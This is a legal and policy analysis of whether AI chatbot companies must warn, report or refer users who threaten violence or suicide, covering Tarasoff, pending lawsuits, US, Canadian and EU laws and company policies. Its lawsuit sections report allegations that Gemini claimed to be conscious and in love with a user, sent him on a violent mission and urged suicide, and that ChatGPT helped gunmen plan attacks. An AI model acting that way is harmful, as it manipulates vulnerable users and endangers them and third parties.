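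One reply comes from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who wondered whether a therapist's duty might suit chatbots "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist" (Tech Policy Lab, *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*, 2026). That would fit a user who has confided in a chatbot every night for months, but not one who typed a few violent scenarios. A broader reply is that the company has some control over users because it can suspend their accounts, and a therapist does not have much more control over an outpatient like Poddar.

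Human review makes the comparison with clinicians more convincing. An employee who reads one person's messages, weighs the danger and decides what to do is doing something like a clinician's job, although with less training and without meeting the person. OpenAI took all of these steps in June 2025, so its position is very different from that of a company that only stored the messages.

In *Tarasoff*, the therapist's duty to protect conflicted with the duty of confidentiality. AI companies in the United States operate under much looser privacy rules, so Lior thinks it should be easier to require them to disclose threats. She concedes it is ironic that weak digital privacy, which is often criticized, would help public safety here.

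This is the least convincing step in Lior's argument. Weak legal protection does not mean that users expect no privacy, and a disclosure may hurt them as much as it would hurt a patient. The same reasoning would also support a duty for email and cloud-storage companies, yet few people want those companies to search their customers' messages for threats. The step also depends on current law. Altman has compared conversations with AI to conversations with a therapist, which are privileged, and has suggested that similar protection might cover AI. If Congress enacted that protection, this step would no longer hold.

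But OpenAI would then find it harder to reject the therapist's duty, because a therapist's privilege has exceptions for danger to others, and a company that asks for the privilege can't easily refuse the exceptions. Lior's point is also limited to the United States. OpenAI wanted the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed partly because of British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley did not find that reason sufficient.

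**Identifiable victims.** Poddar threatened an identifiable person, Tarasoff, but many chatbot users who write about violence don't identify a target, so it is unclear whom the company should warn. Lior leaves courts to decide how specific a threat must be.

Reporting to the police would partly solve the problem of threats that name no specific victim, because police can investigate a plan to attack "a school" even though nobody could warn every parent. A negligence claim would still require a duty to the person who was hurt, and a court that follows *Thompson* may hold that a general threat creates no duty to any particular person. A legislature could require companies to notify the police without settling whether they owe that duty, but a court deciding a damages claim would have to address it.

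Even clinicians are poor at predicting who will become violent, and moderators lack clinical training. Moderators may report many people who were venting, writing fiction or saying untrue things, like the Florida man who told ChatGPT about guns he did not own.

The usual answer is that therapists owe the duty even though they too predict violence poorly. The duty can also be written to require less prediction, as in California's statute, which requires therapists to act on a stated threat and not on a general impression of danger. A moderator can recognise a threat such as "I'm going to kill her on Friday" without training in psychology.

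That version of the duty might not have required a report in the Tumbler Ridge case. Before June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios to ChatGPT, but nothing yet public shows that she told it she would carry out a particular attack. A rule broad enough to require a report about her would also cover many novelists, gamers, and people with violent thoughts they will never act on. Deciding how many false reports to accept to prevent one massacre involves policing and trust as much as tort law.

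A therapist sees dozens of patients, while the largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Lior worries that a broad duty would push companies to monitor all of them, and might raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If the government makes a private company search people's messages, a court may treat the search as the government's own.

A duty limited to conversations that employees have already reviewed largely avoids this, since it doesn't require any new searching. Employees can also review only so many conversations, so the company wouldn't have to make hundreds of millions of decisions. However, such a duty gives companies an incentive to review less. If a company reviews 1,000 flags a week instead of 10,000, wilful blindness would be hard to prove, because the company can plausibly blame its budget.

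Lior uses the case of Jonathan Gavalas, whose account was flagged 38 times, to illustrate why a duty is needed. But her narrow duty arises only after human review, so Google would have owed him no warning or intervention under it unless someone there had read at least one of the flags. To cover his case, she would need a second duty, to review serious flags with reasonable care. That duty is defensible, but it brings back much of the dispute about scale.

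Lior's proposal has a practical attraction for plaintiffs, who would not have to prove that a chatbot is a "product" or explain what went wrong inside the model. They could instead ask what the company's employees knew and what they did next, questions that juries can understand.

### The lawsuits in December 2026

The Tumbler Ridge litigation is the largest test of these arguments. It had grown to 37 claims after 30 plaintiffs joined, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued. The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. By 18 September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' suits, according to Weichel's (2026) *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Its argument that it had no duty to warn became public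 in unredacted form on 7 December, several weeks after the company filed it.

In Florida, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's staff had read the chats, so the company cannot make the first argument in the same form.

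A third group of cases involves people who killed themselves. Gavalas's father sued Google on 4 March 2026. He alleges that the Gemini chatbot convinced his son that it was conscious and in love with him, sent him on a violent "mission" at an airport and, when that failed, urged him to kill himself (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*). Google responded that Gemini made clear it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times (Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). If the airport allegation is true, strangers were also in danger, so the case is relevant to the duty to protect third parties.

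The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. Their complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, includes claims for "failure to warn", but in product liability this usually means failing to warn customers about the product's dangers, not failing to warn a parent or the police about the customer. The same is true of the product claims in Jane Doe's complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). She also pleads ordinary negligence and negligent entrustment, a claim one might bring against a person who lent a car to someone who was drunk.

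These families are suing over inaction without relying on *Tarasoff*. In the suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could have built a safer design with "robust crisis escalation," according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). On that theory, ChatGPT was defective because it had no working way to pass a suicidal message to a human. A court that accepted the theory would not need to find a special relationship, because a manufacturer already owes a duty to make its product reasonably safe. California also lets injured bystanders sue over defective products, so a stranger whom a user attacked could try the same argument.

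| Lawsuit | Who was harmed | What the company allegedly knew | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge cases | Pupils, staff, families | Staff reviewed and banned the shooter's account | Motions to dismiss pending |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | A stalking victim | It had flagged and deactivated the stalker's account | No ruling on duty |
| Florida State University case | A man killed in the shooting | Disputed; OpenAI says it could not have known | Widow opposing dismissal |
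| *Gavalas v. Google* | The user | Its systems flagged the account 38 times | No ruling on duty |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | The user, aged 16 | Its systems flagged hundreds of messages | OpenAI denies causing the death; no ruling on duty |

### What judges have decided

The most important ruling so far concerns a user's own death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's suit against Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, over the suicide of her teenage son. The surviving claims included wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers say the central issue is whether the underlying model is a defective product whose foreseeable harms the companies had a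 legal duty to prevent.

Conway decided only whether the claims could go ahead if Garcia's allegations were true. A duty not to release a dangerous product to a teenager is also quite different from a duty to call the police about an adult. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling.

A federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause or dismiss a case against OpenAI about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had argued that a similar case was already under way in state court. Seeborg accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", Courthouse News reported. His ruling was about which court should hear the dispute and did not settle whether OpenAI owed the mother any duty.

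California's test for causation is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. No reported ruling in these cases decides that question on the evidence. In *Raine*, OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

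Causation takes more steps to prove when the claim is a failure to call the police. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have to show that officers who heard about the account in June 2025 would probably have done something that still mattered the following February, such as removing guns from the house or getting Van Rootselaar into treatment. Officers may talk to a dangerous man and let him go, as they did with Poddar. Causation is easier to prove for the claim that ChatGPT actively helped Van Rootselaar, because it does not depend on what the police would have done. Against that claim, OpenAI will cite its refusals and the 90% fall in her use.

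Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, so it protects a forum from most lawsuits over its users' posts. Courts have not settled how far it protects a company whose own model wrote the words, and none of the rulings described here resolves the question. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, a judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision does not bind other courts and that the appeals court may never affirm it.

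Section 230 is probably a weaker defence against a claim that the company should have warned someone. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a networking site for models knew that two men were using it to find women to drug and rape, and had warned nobody. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because a warning would not have required the owner to remove or edit anything users had posted. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn her. Corley's court has to follow the ruling on Section 230.

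Companies have also relied on the First Amendment. Conway was not persuaded at that early stage, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism). The Florida State widow is now fighting a similar defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The defence suits claims about ChatGPT's replies better than claims about a failure to warn, because a company that told nobody about a threat was not expressing anything to the victims.

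Corley may never have to rule on the duty to warn. OpenAI has also argued *forum non conveniens*, meaning that another country's courts would be better suited to the case. If she agrees, the families may have to start again in British Columbia, where *Tarasoff* is not binding. Canada's closest precedent is *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a psychiatrist learned that a man awaiting sentence planned to kidnap and kill sex workers in one part of Vancouver. The man had named no victim, but the Supreme Court of Canada found the group he threatened specific enough to let the psychiatrist disclose the plan. The court did not decide whether the psychiatrist would have been liable for staying silent.

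## Which laws already require AI companies to report or respond?

Courts are still deciding whether AI companies owe a duty to the people their users threaten, but legislatures have imposed narrower duties that don't depend on a special relationship. In the United States, federal law requires companies to report the sexual exploitation of children, and a growing number of states require chatbots to refer suicidal users to help. A Canadian bill would require companies to disclose how often they call the police. The European Union has the broadest duty, which is to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but it is unclear whether that duty applies to chatbots.

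### Reporting the sexual exploitation of children

Under section 2258A of Title 18 of the United States Code, a provider must report certain crimes against children to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* set the current trigger, which requires a report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of facts that reveal an "apparent violation". The provider must know facts that suggest a crime, but doesn't have to establish that one took place. The section has no "should have known" test, so a chat log that nobody has read does not trigger it.

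The Act applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services. The second category covers computer storage and processing offered to the public, which describes ChatGPT reasonably well. The large AI companies behave as though the law covers them. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs in the Americas for xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, told the Senate that xAI was committed to its obligations under section 2258A. An employer that offers an HR assistant only to its own staff fits the category less well, but the company that supplies the assistant may still be a provider.

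Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains that providers do not have to look for these crimes. Subsection (f) rules out any duty to monitor users or scan what they send. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which Lior also raises as a problem with making AI companies monitor all their users. Defendants caught through provider reports have argued that the provider was searching on behalf of the police. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected that argument about AOL, partly because an earlier version of the law required AOL to report what it found but not to search. If Congress required scanning, defendants would have a much better chance of getting the evidence thrown out.

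A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined. The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, raised the maximum fine for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. The maximum for later failures is $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones. Providers must also preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days.

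### Can words alone trigger a report?

Until 2024 the duty covered only offences involving "child pornography", which federal law defines as visual material. The REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and online enticement. Enticement means using the internet, a phone or the post to persuade, or try to persuade, someone under 18 to take part in illegal sexual activity. A conversation without images can reveal either crime.

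Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write messages persuading a 13-year-old he met in an online game to come to his flat for sex. Once an employee has read the request, the company knows of an apparent attempt at enticement and must report it.

Victims' disclosures are harder to classify. If the sixteen-year-old types "my supervisor keeps touching me" into ChatGPT, she may be describing a crime, but not one on the federal list. Section 2258A therefore doesn't require an OpenAI reviewer who reads her message to report it, although a Californian teacher who read it would have to call the authorities. If she adds that he texts her at night asking for sex, his texts may amount to enticement. If he photographs her undressed, he may be producing child sexual abuse material, even if she never uploads a picture. The statute's wording doesn't limit the duty to crimes committed on the provider's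 own service. But NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes the duty as covering what companies become aware of "on their platforms and servers", and a company could argue that this excludes texts sent through another firm's app.

The section does not apply when a boy writes that his father beats him. When a child confides in a general chatbot, the federal duty therefore depends largely on whether the abuser used a camera or a phone, and only loosely on how much danger the child is in.

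Fiction is mostly outside the reporting requirement too, because a story about an invented child doesn't reveal any of the listed crimes. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who try to get ChatGPT to write stories that put minors in sexual situations. OpenAI bans these users, and reports them to NCMEC when apparent abuse material is involved, for example when a user uploads it as part of a role-play. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives it a chance to ban the user.

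The law also allows, but doesn't require, a provider to tell NCMEC about facts indicating that someone is planning or is about to commit an offence involving child pornography.

### What the reports contain

Few of the AI companies' reports seem to come from anything a user confided. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of the year. In 12,614, a file matched the digital fingerprint of known material, and in another 2,018, a classifier flagged material that was not already on a list. Only 193, about 1.3%, concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. OpenAI's reports for the same months covered 126,226 pieces of content, almost one for every report, which also suggests most were about files.

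NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts only about 3,000 of them in the category that includes chat-based exploitation. The true number may be higher, since another 133,000 reports didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used the AI.

Amazon's AI division supplied 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. They came from scanning material gathered to train AI models, not from conversations. In early 2025, they made up most of an apparent surge in AI-related abuse. According to Stanford CIS, Amazon explained that none of the material was AI-generated and that every report matched known images of real victims. When Amazon later had people check the reports, it found that 99.6% were false positives and 4,376 were genuine, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields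 Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon retracted the false reports and now has people review what it finds on the public web before it reports anything.

Even the genuine reports were of little use when they arrived. None of Amazon's 1.1 million identified a suspect or a location, because the company had designed its system not to keep that information. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026) describes similar problems at other companies. More than 90% of xAI's reports were at first unusable because they said too little about the user. Lightspeed Systems sells monitoring software to schools and should know which district a pupil is in, but none of its 1,549 reports included a usable location. Over 80% of the Snapchat reports on which police gave feedback produced no results.

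The law requires a provider to make a report but leaves the contents, including the user's identity and location, to the provider's "sole discretion". A company risks a large fine if it misses a case, but usually risks nothing if it sends a mistaken or nearly empty report, because another section protects providers from most lawsuits over their reporting. Companies therefore have good reason to report whatever their software flags and little legal reason to check it first.

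The REPORT Act brought in more reports. Enticement reports rose 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323%. Companies had not previously had to report trafficking, and NCMEC regards the new figure as a more realistic picture of the crime. But Meta alone sent nearly 1.2 million reports in these two categories, and the police could not pursue many of them. Among the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that year, NCMEC's staff had to find the roughly 53,000, or one in 400, that they escalated as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

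Report quality improved in 2026 after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to eight of the companies in April. By August, NCMEC had reported substantive changes at all eight. xAI had resubmitted old reports with names, email addresses and locations, and had begun to include the prompts used to generate images. The companies made these changes without a change in the law, so they could have made them earlier, and section 2258A does not require them to continue.

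Section 2258A does not cover an adult's suicidal message, a beating, or a plan to shoot classmates, so it would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar.

### Referring the user to help

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

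California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as virtual friends. It excludes bots used only for customer service, a firm's own operations and certain other limited purposes. SB 243 therefore doesn't protect an office worker who mentions suicide to her employer's HR assistant, but it would protect her if she typed the same words into a companion app at home.

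Under SB 243, an operator may let its companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. Under the protocol, the operator must show users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. Anthropic's transparency page links to one for Claude. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

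From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and the reports may not contain users' personal information. The total counts referrals rather than people, so one user who sees the hotline number 50 times adds 50. A company that shows the hotline number at any hint of sadness will therefore appear to have more suicidal users than one that waits for a clear statement.

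Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Article 47 of New York's General Business Law requires similar detection and referral but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

SB 243 requires companies to refer suicidal users to help, but not to tell anyone else about them. A company that shows a suicidal sixteen-year-old the number for 988 has made the required referral, whether or not she calls. It doesn't have to contact her parents, find out where she is, or have an employee read the conversation. The state will eventually learn that the chatbot issued a referral, but not who received it.

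The basic referral is also the part chatbots already did well in tests by Nepal and colleagues. A single notice does nothing for a user who refuses the help it offers.

Three of the laws due to take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's is the most specific. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the operator must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the AI provides "additional intervention". The AI could ask what is stopping the user from calling, which the tested chatbots seldom did, and the intervention need not include telling a human. None of the duties that Tobey and colleagues describe obliges a company to notify a relative, a clinician or the police, though a company could choose to include this in its escalation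 procedure.

The laws vary in other ways that affect disclosures:

- Several extend the required protocol beyond suicide and self-harm to matters such as severe emotional crises, eating disorders and violence to others. A user who announces a plan to hurt someone may then have to be shown a crisis line, but the intended victim still learns nothing.
- Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, without requiring it to sustain a relationship.
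- Hawaii is the only one of the twelve with no exception for business bots or other narrow uses, so an employer there should not assume that its HR assistant is exempt.
- Connecticut forbids companies to offer a companion bot to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most of the other states ask for reasonable measures to prevent harm.

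Tobey and colleagues are lawyers at DLA Piper, which advises companies on complying with such laws. They compare what the statutes require. How regulators will enforce those requirements is still unsettled. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced a Digital Safety Act four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as part of *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The bill had its first reading on 10 June and is not known to have passed by December 2026. If it passes, the Act will take effect only when the cabinet orders it, and regulations will have to set how many users a chatbot must have for the Act to apply. The provisions below come from the first-reading text, which Parliament can amend.

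The bill covers chatbots that are publicly accessible in Canada and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including friendship or therapeutic support. Like California's definition, this one looks broad enough to include ChatGPT. The bill would not cover an assistant available only on an employer's intranet.

When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure anyone, Section 51 requires the chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services. Those services must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a person. SB 243 does not require that a person be available to respond.

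Section 51 is less clear about what the chatbot should do after the interruption. Ending the conversation could do the harm that Saltz and Leibowicz warned of, but the section could be read as requiring only a pause to make the referral. It is also hard to find a suitable service for a user who wants to kill someone else, since most crisis lines are mainly for people in distress.

Notifying the police comes under other sections, none of which makes it compulsory. Under section 17, a new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when operators "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the "imminent and credible" risk in OpenAI's policy because the danger need not be imminent. It might well have covered the account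 that OpenAI's staff debated in June 2025. But ignoring the guidelines would not in itself break the law.

Section 58 requires each operator to submit a digital safety plan. Paragraph (1)(f) requires the plan to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. An operator with no criteria could comply by stating that in the plan. Paragraph (1)(g) requires an operator that has notified the police to give the number of notifications, the name of each agency and the circumstances.

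The public would see a shorter version that omits the circumstances of any notification and other details that could prejudice an investigation. Operators may also withhold trade secrets and confidential technical information, and some will probably argue that their criteria fall into those categories. Even so, the published plan should reveal more than the quarterly total OpenAI now publishes.

The count includes cases in which a company called the police but not those in which employees reviewed a threat and decided against calling. OpenAI's decision in June 2025 would not have been counted. The Commission could ask for such cases through regulations. Without those cases, it would be hard to tell a careful company from one that rarely refers anybody to the police.

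Section 52 requires operators to implement any measures that regulations prescribe for when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Read literally, this means regulations could even require operators to call the police. The Commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression before making such a rule, and an operator would no doubt argue that Parliament chose to deal with police reports through guidelines instead.

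Section 12 exempts operators from searching proactively for harmful content, but this exemption doesn't extend to detecting suicidal messages. "Harmful content" is defined to cover things like incitement to violence and material that induces children to hurt themselves, but not a user's own statement that she wants to die. To comply with section 51, an operator would need some way of detecting such statements as users make them.

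### Suspected crimes and the Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to the duty that the Tumbler Ridge families want an American court to recognise. When a hosting provider becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons", it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which state that is, it must inform the authorities of the member state where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol (the EU's police agency), or both.

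A provider's suspicion of a crime is enough to trigger the duty, even if the provider can't identify a victim. The crime may have already happened, be happening now or be likely to happen. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France, the debate among OpenAI's employees about calling the police would have been good evidence that at least some of them had a suspicion. OpenAI could still have replied that its employees did not think an attack was likely. As in the United States, the duty depends on what the provider becomes aware of, and the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users.

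Article 18 is broad enough to cover crimes that victims may not want reported. A woman who tells a chatbot that her husband tried to strangle her has given the provider information about a crime that threatened her life. The article makes no exception for a victim who doesn't want the police involved, though she may have good reasons, such as fear of what her husband will do after the police leave. A user's own suicidal thoughts don't normally suggest a crime and so don't trigger the article.

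Article 18 applies to an AI company's chatbot only if the chatbot is a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information provided by a user at the user's request. No court is known to have decided whether chatbots qualify. The argument that they do is that ChatGPT keeps past conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them, much as a cloud-storage service does. The opposing argument is that people use a chatbot to get new text, which the company's model produces, and that storage is incidental. Private chats are not exempt, because Article 18 covers all hosting services, including those that don't publish what users post.

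I find the argument for hosting stronger for Article 18, because the duty concerns what the provider learns from the user, and the user's messages are information she provided, regardless of who wrote the replies. The argument is much weaker for a temporary chat that the user has asked the company not to save.

The companies' own filings don't settle whether they host their users' private conversations under the EU Digital Services Act, because the Act's reporting rules apply to other online intermediaries as well as hosts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies a report by its Irish subsidiary. Anthropic publishes reports for "certain features" of Claude.ai that it accepts are within the Act's scope. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions action its outside search provider took against web addresses, which suggests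 that web search is one of those features.

### The duties side by side

The California and New York laws stand here for the basic referral duty that all twelve states share.

| Law | Trigger | What the company must do | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2258A (United States) | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material, enticement or child sex trafficking | Report it and preserve the contents for a year | NCMEC, which makes reports available to police | Up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones |
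| SB 243 (California) | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service; report yearly totals from July 2027 | The user; the state receives only totals and protocols | Private lawsuit for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Article 47 (New York) | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Detect this and refer the user to a crisis service | The user | Up to $15,000 a day |
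| Colorado, Georgia and Oregon laws (from 2027) | Repeated or severe signs of crisis | Follow an escalation procedure | The user; no outside recipient specified | Depends on the state |
| Bill C-34, section 51 (Canada, not known to have passed) | User expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure | Interrupt and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans | The user | Monetary penalties, with maximums linked to global revenue |
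| Bill C-34, section 58 (Canada, not known to have passed) | Operating a regulated chatbot | Disclose any criteria for notifying police and count the notifications | The Digital Safety Commission; the public sees a shorter version | Monetary penalties, with maximums linked to global revenue |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 (EU, if chatbots are hosting services) | Awareness of information suggesting a crime that threatens life or safety | Promptly pass on the suspicion and all relevant information | Police or judicial authorities, or in some cases Europol | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

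## What do AI companies' own referral policies say, and how are they used?

If a man in Ohio tells a chatbot that he is going to shoot his brother, no federal statute requires the company to call the police. Courts have not settled whether the company owes the brother any legal duty, and state chatbot laws would at most require it to show the man a crisis line. Whether the company reports the threat therefore depends on its own policy and how its staff apply it.

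### What the Stored Communications Act allows

Section 2702 of Title 18, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids email and cloud-storage companies to disclose the contents of their customers' messages voluntarily. Under the emergency exception, subsection (b)(8), a provider may disclose contents to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Other exceptions cover the customer's consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, and messages that the provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime.

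These exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it, so a company that reads the threat to the brother and does nothing has not broken the Act. The emergency exception covers only disclosure to government bodies, so a company would need another exception to tell the brother what the man had written.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to chatbots. Congress was thinking mainly of messages between people, and a prompt goes to a machine. The Act also protects material that customers send to a service for storage or processing. That fits chatbot use better, but the protection applies only if the provider has no authority to use the contents for other purposes. A company that reserves the right to train its models on users' chats may fall outside it.

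Whether the Act applies makes little difference when someone's life is threatened. The company may call the police if the Act applies, and has even more freedom if it doesn't, subject to its own promises and other privacy laws. The Act matters more for referrals about non-emergencies, such as a plan to damage property, because a company covered by it would need another exception to make the referral.

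### Eight conditions for a referral

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, set out conditions for proactive referral and compared companies' published policies with them. They used Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to judge whether sharing information respects the norms of the setting where someone disclosed it. For example, a patient expects her doctor to discuss a lump with a specialist, but not with her employer.

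The researchers assume that a user's words should be used only to produce a reply. Scanning them for danger, letting an employee read them, sending them to the police and using them in a prosecution each changes who receives the words or why they are used, so each needs its own justification. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect.

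Most of the conditions for a referral come from three sets of American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: HIPAA's exception for serious threats, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, and California's rules for psychotherapists. A referral that fails a "required" condition cannot be justified. A company can set aside a "presumptive" condition only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. A "recommended" condition protects users but is not essential.

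| Condition | Strength | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules demand it |
| 2. Imminent harm | Presumptive | An absolute rule would miss concrete preparations with no date |
| 3. Identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | Only the California rules demand it |
| 4. A decision based on facts in the conversation, human review, and advance publication of the facts that count | Required | Software makes mistakes, and an arrest is hard to undo |
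| 5. Police for risks to others, crisis or emergency services for self-harm | Recommended | Fear of coercion can stop people seeking help, though HIPAA allows calls to the police |
| 6. Only the necessary information, of types published in advance | Required | A full transcript can expose private matters unrelated to the danger |
| 7. Separate state control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Preventing harm and punishing someone are different purposes |
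| 8. Published criteria and procedures, and notice to the user afterwards | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Users need to foresee and contest referrals, but early notice could defeat their purpose |

The second condition is the most debatable. All three sets of rules require imminence in some form, so the researchers could have required it too under their own method. They weakened it because a user may write that he has bought a gun for an attack before choosing a date or place. Their exception allows a referral in that case if the preparations are concrete and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so.

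They also apply the conditions to simpler examples. A company should not refer an angry user to the police for writing "I want to kill them" with no sign of means or preparation. It should refer a user who writes that he will attack a particular person tonight with a knife he owns, but pass on only the threat and the details needed to identify the user. If a user plans to kill his family and then himself, the company should tell the police about the danger to the family and refer the suicide risk to a crisis service.

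The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting might not have met these conditions for reporting, because no evidence made public so far shows that the user had made concrete preparations before the ban. For such users, Cheon and colleagues would rely on warnings, account restrictions and information about counselling, although they acknowledge that suspending the account did not prevent the attack.

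### What six companies publish

Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents in October 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They included privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices, and policies and reports on government requests. Three of the study's authors independently judged each company on the first six conditions and on the two parts of the eighth, for a total of 48 judgements. They left out the seventh because it applies to the state. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 final judgements (85%), and the majority decided the rest.

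| Company | Risks that may lead to disclosure | Who decides | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others | Trained staff | Types given, no limit on amount |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Not stated | Types given, "limited information" |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud, property and breaches of its terms | Not stated | Not specified |
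| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property | Not stated | Types given, but the list is open-ended |
| xAI | Threats to personal safety, rights or property | Not stated | Types given, no limit on amount |
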